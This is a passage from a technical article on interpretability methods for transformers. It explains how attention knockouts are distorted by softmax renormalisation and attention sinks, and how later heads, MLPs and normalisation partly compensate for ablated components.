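A small effect can also hide a working route that a stronger one usually overrides. Khan and colleagues trained another version of their model on examples with changed names, so that it learned to rely on the descriptions. It followed a misplaced name on 11.2% of questions, and blocking the name edges lowered this to 4.7%. When they blocked the description edges instead, the rate rose to 56–58% in this version and another trained the same way. Both models still used the names, even though the descriptions usually decided the answer.

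## What does the softmax do when an edge is blocked?

A knockout also changes the edges that stay open. A query position's attention weights sum to one, so when the experimenter blocks one key position, the softmax divides that position's weight among the others. This can make the blocked position look much more or much less important than it is, even if its information has no other route.

### How the head's output changes

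Consider one head at one query position, with output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ before the output matrix. The experimenter blocks a key position that has weight $w$ and value vector $v$. The other scores in that head stay the same, so the other weights keep their proportions, but they now have to sum to one instead of $1-w$. Each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-w)$, and the new output is

$$o' = \frac{o - wv}{1-w}.$$

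Subtracting the old output gives

$$o' - o = \frac{w}{1-w}\,(o - v).$$

The numerator of the first formula removes the blocked value, and the denominator scales up the rest. In the three-token example, "Music" had a weight of 0.67, so $w/(1-w)$ is about 2. Since $o - v$ is (−0.91, 0.58), the knockout changes the output by (−1.82, 1.15). The knockout triples the contributions of "owned" and "by", while setting the value of "Music" to zero would leave them unchanged.

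The same formulas cover a group of blocked positions if $w$ is their total weight and $v$ is the weighted average of their values.

Two simple cases show how far the result can be from what the blocked position contributed. The values are single numbers instead of vectors, and the experimenter intervenes on the first key in each row.

| Case | Weights | Values | Normal output | After a knockout | After zeroing the value |
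|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys with equal values | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One key with a large weight and no value | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the first case, each key supplies half of the output, but blocking either one changes nothing because $o - v = 0$. The softmax moves the blocked key's weight to the other key. In the second case, the blocked key supplies none of the output, but blocking it makes the output ten times larger.

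The amplification rises steeply with the blocked weight. It is 1.1 times for a weight of 0.1, 2 times for 0.5, 10 times for 0.9 and 100 times for 0.99. Averaging the weights over heads can hide this. If two heads give the blocked position weights of 0.5 and 0.99, the average of 0.745 suggests an amplification of about 4, but the actual factors are 2 and 100.

### Important keys that look unimportant

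In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the first case attention self-repair. It happens inside the softmax, so it is separate from any compensation by later heads.

They also proved that the problem affects gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal quantity changes very slightly. Researchers often use gradients as a cheap substitute for thousands of separate interventions. Let $z$ be the logit of the answer, $s_j$ the score of key $j$, and $g_j$ the rate at which $z$ changes with the weight $\alpha_j$. Raising $s_j$ raises $\alpha_j$ and lowers every other weight. Adding up these effects gives

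$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Suppose that all the keys with a weight above some small threshold $\epsilon$ have the same $g$. Their terms in the sum are zero, because what the logit gains from one key it loses from the others. Only the keys with tiny weights are left, so

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \epsilon\,\alpha_j \sum_{k:\,\alpha_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|.$$

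As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so does the gradient with respect to the scores, however strongly the answer depends on the weights. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 0 give three keys weights of 0.4955, 0.4955 and 0.009. If the gradient $g$ with respect to the weights is 1 for the first two keys and 0 for the third, the gradient with respect to the first key's score is only 0.0045.

The proof holds even if the value vectors differ, as long as they raise the answer's logit equally. For example, one key might supply "technology company" and another "based in California". If both raise the logit of "Apple" equally, each could hide the other's importance.

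To test this in real models, Edin and colleagues first selected the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. Among these, they looked for cases where a query position gave more than 1% of its attention to at least two keys and the values of $g$ for those keys were nearly equal. They then removed the two largest scores separately and together. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against a document, the effect of removing both scores in Llama-3.2-1B was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They report the same pattern in other models and datasets. The study covers seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

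They found such cases in every input, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on thresholds that the researchers chose only to get a manageable set of examples. The counts show that redundancy within a head is common, but they don't measure the share of knockouts it affects.

Their remedy leaves the model's normal run unchanged. When computing gradients, they divide all the scores by a temperature of 2 before applying the softmax, which makes the weights more even. In the example above, the third key's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063. Because this key contributes differently from the other two, its larger weight raises the expression for the gradient from 0.0045 to 0.030. The result approximates the effect of changing several scores at once.

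This correction is one of three in their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The other two deal with normalisation and with multiplication inside the network. On average, GIM was better than earlier gradient methods at finding the components behind a behaviour, but the softmax correction may account for little of that improvement. In a related test, the researchers ranked input tokens by importance and measured how much the output changed when they removed the top-ranked ones. Removing the softmax correction lowered the average score across 30 combinations of model and dataset only from 0.67 to 0.66. Removing one of the other two corrections instead lowered it to 0.55 in one case and 0.36 in the other.

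Whether to measure the joint effect depends on the question. If an experimenter wants to know whether the model needs a particular token, blocking that token alone is the right test, and it may well show that the model doesn't. If they want to know whether the model uses the information in the token, they also have to block the other keys that supply the same information. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their method always assumes the second question.

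### Why models have attention sinks

The second case is common in language models because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Sinks also form on punctuation marks, on separator tokens in older models such as BERT, and on patches of plain background in vision models.

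A common explanation is that a head often has nothing relevant to attend to, but its weights still have to sum to one. By attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that softmax models must do this to solve some tasks. In the task it studied, each sequence begins with a fixed start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else, it must output zero.

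For a model with one attention layer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the model gives ordinary tokens a noticeable weight at a position where it should output zero. Their values must then be close to zero. (Larger values might cancel out in one sequence, but the output must also be zero in shorter sequences, where there is less to cancel.)
2. At the trigger, the model needs those same values to compute the average. If they are close to zero, it can't tell different tokens apart, and the average will be wrong.
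3. To avoid this, it must give nearly all of its attention to the start token wherever it should output zero.

For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also proved that the task needs no sink if the model uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. As predicted, at positions other than the trigger, small trained models with softmax put nearly all their attention on the start token, while those with ReLU put almost none there.

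The task is simple, but some heads in real models do something similar. Ran-Milo cites earlier work on a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The theorem doesn't show that every sink has this function.

### Unimportant keys that look important

When the sink is blocked, a head can no longer attend to it to leave the output nearly unchanged. Knocking out other tokens is also much more disruptive if the sink is blocked with them. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to the sink, 0.08 to the subject and 0.02 to one other word.

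| Blocked | Weight left | Amplification of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Sink | 0.10 | 10 |
| Sink and subject | 0.02 | 50 |

If the sink stays open, it receives nearly all of the subject's weight, and the rest of the output hardly changes. If the experimenter blocks both the subject and the sink, a word that had received almost no weight now determines the head's entire output.

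Geva and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments on factual recall. Blocking the subject also blocks the first position if the sentence begins with the subject; otherwise, blocking the relation blocks it. Because the models depend on the first position whatever word is there, Geva and colleagues repeated the main experiment in an appendix without blocking that position.

When the first position was left open, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation anywhere in layers 5 to 20 had lowered the probability by about 20%, but the drop was below 5% with the first position open, so most of that effect had come from blocking the first position.

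Their main conclusion holds under this test, because the subject and the relation still produced clear peaks at different layers. The sizes of the effects are less certain, but it would be wrong to treat the whole difference between 60% and 40% as an artefact, since the first token can be part of the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", leaving the first position unblocked lets the last position read from "Beats".

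Another result from GPT-J suggests that the first position rarely supplies the answer by itself. Attention extracted the answer in none of the sentences when the last position could attend only to the first, compared with 24.8% when it could attend only to itself.

### Does blocking a sink always do damage?

The formula describes a head's output, but later layers can respond unexpectedly when that output changes. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the start token in a version of the robot model π0.5. In layer 1, the tokens that represent the robot's planned movements gave the start token 78% of their attention, averaged over heads. The start token's value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for text tokens.

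One study intervened on the start token in three ways and measured how much the planned movements changed. It also counted how many of 250 attempts at simulated household tasks succeeded.

| Intervention on the start token | Median change in movements | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Knockout | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value taken from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |

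Because the start token's value is so small, the formula predicts that a knockout will usually change a head's output more than zeroing the value does. But zeroing the value changed the movements more than the knockout did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the start token's value acts as a nearly constant offset. The model needs this offset, but a value from another scene works just as well.

Setting the value to zero even made the robot succeed more often. A second run gave a smaller gain, of 6 percentage points. The researchers don't settle why this happens, and they don't expect the gain to carry over to other models. The small rise after the knockout could be due to chance.

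A sink's share of attention is also a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compressed each passage of text into one artificial input vector, from which an unmodified language model could reproduce it word for word. When they placed this vector before the original text, it became a sink that took 20–60% of the attention in some layers. It also made the model worse at other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 62% to 41%.

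The most likely cause seemed to be the attention that the vector drew away from the text, so they blocked all attention to the vector, one layer at a time. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed neither HellaSwag accuracy nor the model's ability to reproduce the passage. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced that ability and, if anything, slightly improved HellaSwag accuracy.

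Cumulative knockouts showed more clearly where the harm occurred. When blocking began at the first layer and moved up, covering the first several layers was enough to restore normal accuracy on HellaSwag. When it began at the last layer and moved down, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers. The vector therefore did its damage in the early layers, and its large share of attention in later layers was a side effect. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

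These results also show that blocking a position that receives a lot of attention can be harmless, possibly because another token, such as the first token of the original text, takes over as the sink. The amplification would then be small, as in the first row of the table with the subject and the sink.

### Models that need sinks less

Some newer models let a head ignore the text without a sink. One approach adds an extra slot to the softmax. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses a version in which the slot has a fixed score of zero and a value of zero:

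$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the rest goes to the slot. The formula for a knockout still holds if we count the slot as one more key. The experimenter never blocks that key, so the amplification is limited. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the slot, no knockout of real tokens can scale the remaining contributions by more than a factor of 2.5. Blocking every real token is also safe, because the output is then zero.

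OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a slot like this with a learned score. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that the slot receives 34–48% of the model's attention. In a small model trained for the same study, adding the slot reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. The same knockout can therefore disrupt a model with a slot much less than one without, even if both use the blocked token in the same way.

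Another approach, gated attention, multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the input and can be close to zero. Ran-Milo writes that sinks don't appear in such models, but *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating only reduced the attention on the sink, by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, and mostly left the sink at the same position. Experimenters therefore still have to check gated models for sinks.

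### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to leave the sink open. This removes the largest source of amplification, but if the sink holds real content, as "Beats" does, some of that information stays available. The experimenter also has to find the sink. When *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence marker, the marker became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests on models without gating. The rule "never block the first token" would have left the wrong position open. It is safer to measure, for each head, the attention each position receives in an unmodified run.

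The remedy for redundant keys is to block them together. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 20 candidate keys form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. Blocking all the candidates and then reopening them one at a time, as Liang and Pan did with latent vectors, takes fewer runs. But blocking more keys also removes more attention weight. If two redundant keys each have a weight of 0.45, blocking one amplifies the remaining contributions 1.8 times, and blocking both amplifies them tenfold. A large joint effect can therefore come from both the loss of real information and the amplification of whatever else the head was attending to. This also applies to the joint effects that Edin and colleagues measured.

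A control with equal attention mass can help separate the effect of losing the blocked values from the effect of amplifying the rest. The experimenter blocks the keys of interest in one run and unrelated keys with the same total attention weight in another. Both knockouts amplify the remaining contributions by the same factor, so a difference in damage has to come from which values the head lost and which it kept. Blocking the same number of random tokens doesn't ensure equal amplification, because those tokens may receive much less attention.

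The weights have to match in each head and layer, since an equal average can hide very different amplification. No such control exists for a sink that holds more than half of the attention, because all the other keys together hold less than half. In that case, the experimenter can only leave the sink open and match the weights of the other blocked keys.

Zheng and colleagues made a related comparison with the first and last of π0.5's 50 action tokens, which together receive 5.4% of the attention among those tokens, compared with 4% for an average pair. Replacing the value directions of the first and last tokens with those from another scene lowered success by 3 to 7 percentage points, while replacing those of the third and fourth tokens lowered it by 28. The edit didn't change the attention weights, so rescaling can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may arise because the robot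 carries out only the first five planned actions before it plans again, so it never carries out the last one.

Finally, the experimenter can zero the value, or the weight after the softmax, and let the output shrink. The other weights in the head don't grow, so a redundant key can't fully make up for the blocked one. With the two equal keys, the output falls from 2 to 1. The remaining half may still be enough for the model to give the right answer, so a small effect doesn't rule out redundancy. The method can also remove a constant offset that later layers depend on, as it did in π0.5.

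Running both a knockout and value zeroing on the same edges takes little extra work and can show whether rescaling matters. If the knockout does much more damage, the cause is probably that it amplifies the contributions of other keys. If value zeroing does more damage, the head may have another key with the same information. But value zeroing also did more damage for the start token in π0.5, where no other key was redundant, so it is worth checking the attention weights and values before choosing an explanation.

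## Do later components make up for what was removed?

A knockout can look harmless because later heads and MLPs respond to the missing information and restore part of the answer. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurs in later components that the experimenter did not change, unlike what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair, which is redistribution inside a single head. Much of the evidence comes from one small language task, and nearly all of it from removing whole heads or layers rather than single edges.

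### A task with name movers and backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

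Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of them detect that "John" is repeated and steer later heads away from that name. The table describes the heads that produce or oppose the answer at the last position.

| Type | Number | In a normal run | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | |
| Negative heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | Lower it less |
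| Backup heads | 8 | Contribute little to the answer | Raise the logit of "Mary" |

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they knew of by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Their paper calls this a knockout, but it is a mean ablation and does not block any attention edges. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

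Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing both the name movers and the backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Some of the backup heads are active in a normal run. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two copied "John". A head that raises both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, so a head can be very active even when its contribution on that measure is small.

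### From one task to whole layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time while a model completed 1,209 factual sentences. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the answer's logit with the total effect of removing it. The total effect should normally be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but on most sentences it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers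 named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

The late MLPs also responded. In a normal run, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted that answer was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more of the response when the removed layer was early. When the removed layer was as late as layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

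*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what the negative heads do. One of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict will be repeated. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

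In the indirect object task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream and the negative heads suppress it, so removing the name movers leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues summed the changes in every later head's contribution after this removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. This part of the repair requires no spare heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that this kind of opposition already exists in the unmodified model.

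Backup heads instead attend more to the names when the name movers' output is removed, because that output normally makes them attend less. It is less clear what they detect. When McDougall and colleagues edited only the part of the signal that directly encodes the right name, most backup heads' contributions barely changed.

### How much comes back?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair extends beyond such narrow tasks. They removed individual heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on ordinary text, using outputs from unrelated text as replacements. They defined self-repair as

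$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Heads in the later layers of all these model families showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and very noisy. For the same head, some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others the correct token's logit rose above its normal value. For some heads with large direct effects, the damage from removing them had no clear relationship to those effects. No fixed correction can therefore convert the measured damage into the head's original contribution.

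Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains. If $S$ is the normalisation scale before the removal and $S'$ the scale after it, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

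Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They calculated this on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. They recommend treating the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise figure. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if half of a head's effect is repaired, 30% of the effect is 60% of the repair.

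They don't report how much of the repair MLP neurons do overall. In the cases they examined, a few neurons in the last MLP layer did much of it, often by erasing less of the answer than usual. For one head in Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved varied from text to text, and many others changed slightly in ways that partly cancelled out.

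Rushing and Nanda suggest that later heads may compensate because models improve their predictions in steps and several heads can do the same task. In their account, the earliest suitable head does the task and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the signal that the task is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. As evidence, they report that backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, they saw little sign of repair for some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

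### Accounting for the missing damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into parts that add up exactly. They use the indirect object task and remove retrieval heads, a broader set of heads chosen for their attention to the names. For each sentence, they calculate how much every head and MLP contributes directly to the logit difference, before and after the removal. The normalisation scale stays at its original value in both calculations. They then define five quantities:

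- $D$, the contribution lost from the removed heads
- $R$, the release of suppression, meaning how much less the negative heads lower the difference
- $B$, the backup response, which is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs
- $N$, the remaining change, due to the final normalisation
- $H$, the output harm, meaning the fall in the actual logit difference.

The logit difference changes by $-D + R + B + N$, and the harm is the negative of that change, so

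$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

The equation holds by construction, because $N$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The empirical question is how large each term is.

When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten retrieval heads that contributed most in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. The backup response accounted for 0.51 of this and the release of suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

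Release can raise the logit difference by only about 0.41, the amount by which the negative heads normally lower it. Removing ten heads already produced more than three quarters of that increase. Removing twenty or more produced a backup response at least twice as large as the release. Even with the largest sets of heads removed, the model still gave the correct name the higher logit on average, although the lost contributions alone would have put the wrong name ahead.

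Normalisation matters less here than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. This may be partly because of the choice of measure. Rescaling multiplies whatever score the researchers track, and the difference between two names' logits is often smaller than the answer's full logit.

In a similar experiment, Gupta and colleagues left the heads in place but stored their weights at very low precision. When they did this to ten heads in Pythia-410M, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. This shows that self-repair can happen without removing a head, but we can't infer much about normal compression from it, because they deliberately made the compression worse than it would be in practice.

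### Does repair weaken in larger models?

Pythia models are useful for comparing models of different sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Gupta and colleagues compared repair in six of them for a lost contribution of 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, repair restored about 0.55 logits, so the output ended slightly above its normal value. In Pythia-12B, the output still fell by about 0.38 logits.

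They also tested on 2,000 new sentences and found somewhat larger losses. The table gives the average results in logits, with the backup response split into heads and MLPs.

| Model | Lost ($D$) | Release ($R$) | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation ($N$) | Harm ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
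| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In these results, repair seems to drop abruptly as models get larger, rather than decline steadily. The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, while in the three larger ones 54–68% of it reached the output. In Pythia-410M, the repair came mainly from the release of suppression, but in the 1B and 1.4B models it came almost entirely from other heads. With only one trained model at each size, the effect of size is hard to separate from differences between training runs.

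Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need more suppression because their middle layers favour the right name too strongly. Suppression normally lowers the logit difference by about 25% of its final value in Pythia-410M and by about 5% in Pythia-12B. The excess preference and the suppression changed in broadly similar ways during training, but the researchers did not test whether one causes the other. The idea also doesn't explain why release was close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models.

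Larger models still have useful backups. In Pythia-12B, the other heads restored only 0.07 logits in total, but when the researchers held 34 of the heads that responded most helpfully at their normal output, the harm rose by 0.30. Helpful and harmful changes in different heads may partly cancel out in the total.

There is less evidence from other model families. In OPT, release made up for a smaller share of a 0.5-logit loss as size increased, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter model it slightly added to the loss. The same trend appeared in the low-precision experiment, where the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. In Pythia, that share rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues report the same kinds of repair after removing heads from Llama 3.1 8B, but they tested only one size, so this doesn't show whether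 repair weakens with scale.

### Would blocking an edge cause the same response?

No published study seems to have measured how later components compensate for an attention knockout. Khan and colleagues used both edge knockouts and head ablations on the same model but did not measure this compensation.

There is still good reason to expect later components to compensate for a blocked edge, because they receive only the residual stream. They respond the same way to a blocked edge and a removed head if both change the stream in the same way. If a name mover at the last position gives "Mary" most of its attention, blocking that edge removes most of the support for "Mary" that the head would have written. The negative heads should then suppress "Mary" less, and the backup heads should attend to it more.

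This is an inference, because a knockout does not leave the same output as an ablation. The softmax gives the blocked weight to other words, possibly including "John". If the head then copies "John", the negative heads may suppress "John", which would also help restore the logit difference.

Some experiments that removed no heads support the inference. McDougall and colleagues changed only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads, which normally attend more to the right name, then attended about equally to both names. In the low-precision experiment, later components compensated for heads that were still active.

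Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related response in normal runs. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and reversed more when that layer's output was stronger. A knockout that weakens one layer's output may therefore also weaken the next layer's correction. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, so it can't explain the repair in GPT-2.

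Compensation also seems to depend on what is removed. Gong and colleagues found that removing other heads with a similar overall effect did not trigger the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model depends on the content removed, not just the size of the change.

Knockout usually blocks an edge in every head across several layers, so later components should have less opportunity to compensate than they would if only a few heads were removed. The next table shows what should happen in the indirect object task.

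| Intervention at the last position | Backup heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the name movers | Can attend to "Mary" | Have less to suppress |
| Block "Mary" in the name movers only | Can attend to "Mary" | Have less to suppress |
| Block "Mary" in every head in the name movers' layers | Can attend to "Mary" only in later layers | Can't attend to "Mary" in the blocked layers; have less to suppress in later ones |
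| Block "Mary" in every head from those layers to the end | Can't attend to "Mary" | Can't attend to "Mary" |

In the last two cases, the knockout itself stops some or all of the negative heads from suppressing "Mary". This raises the logit difference, so the measured effect combines that increase with the drop from losing support for the answer. Late MLPs and the final normalisation can still respond in all four cases.

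Compensation by later layers may also help explain why wider windows tend to produce larger effects. In McGrath and colleagues' example, attention layer 20 compensated for layer 18. A nine-layer knockout centred on layer 18 would cover layers 14 to 22, so layer 20 could not restore the information by attending to the same position. Some of the increase that Geva and colleagues found with wider windows may therefore come from blocking layers that would have compensated, in addition to closing other routes and doing more general damage. The two studies used sentences from the same dataset but tested different models.

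The effect of normalisation is harder to predict. If a head's attention moves to a sink with a value vector close to zero, the head writes less and the residual stream may become shorter, as it often does after an ablation. If the experimenter blocks the sink instead, the head's output can grow and the stream may become longer. Normalisation would then shrink the other contributions and add to the damage.

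The evidence is also weaker for edges far from the readout position. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects on the output, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other functions of a head. Blocking attention between two video frames, for instance, changes information that several later layers then process. Later components could compensate for that change too, but these measurements don't show how much.

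The accounting method of Gupta and colleagues could test this directly when the query position is the readout position. An experimenter would block an edge in one layer, record the fall in the direct contributions of that layer's heads as $D$, and measure the changes in later components as $R$ and $B$. If the edge were blocked in several layers, heads in the later blocked layers would change both because they lost the edge and because earlier layers changed. To separate these effects, the experimenter could first calculate each blocked head's output from its original inputs, with only the edge removed. The fall in the head's contribution would give $D$, and any further change when the whole model runs with the edge blocked would count as a response.

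## Is compensation switched on by the intervention?

Later components that make up for a removed head may have been idle until the removal activated them. Or they may have been responding to the head's output all along, so that the removal changed their input but not how they work. Gong and colleagues describe idle components, which they call dormant backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues instead that self-repair is a response already present in the unmodified model. The difference affects how we should interpret a knockout, because a dormant backup might offset only severe blocks, while a response that is always present would offset part of even a slight one.

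### Backups that matter only after a removal

Gong and colleagues worked mainly with the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The table shows how far the logit difference fell from its normal value of 2.57 when they removed heads separately and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

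The model can lose either group with little harm, but not both, which tests of single heads would miss.

Their method for finding such backups, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set $S$ that the researcher supplies, here the three name movers. It then measures how much every other head's effect grows once $S$ is gone. With $z_M$ for the logits after removing the heads in $M$, the score of head $u$ is

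$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the normal run and averaged over prompts. Even an important head scores zero if removing it has the same effect with and without $S$.

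Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one head at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their example is a model with the logits

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the change that produces the right answer, $q$ is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it, and $b$ is the backup's activation, which is normally 1. When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so neither removing the backup nor changing it slightly affects the output. A head that appears nowhere in the formula gives the same results. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $b$, and removing the backup destroys the answer.

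In GPT-2 small, each method ranked the 141 remaining heads, which include eight known backups. The rankings were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after it. The top of the co-ablation ranking is less accurate than the AUC might suggest, since only four of the first eight heads are known backups.

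The backups can still be identified from a normal run. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only a single head's activation and its effect on the output.

As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and change in the output. With each as the primary set, the average AUC was only 0.40. The known backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of that size. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers held the normalisation scales at their normal values, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about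 80% of their growth.

Another experiment tested whether the backup heads' response affects the answer. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the normal run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The backups' response therefore seems to repair part of the damage. But freezing them would lower the logit difference by the same amount whether the removal switched them on or they had been responding to the name movers all along, so this test can't distinguish the two.

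### A response that was already there

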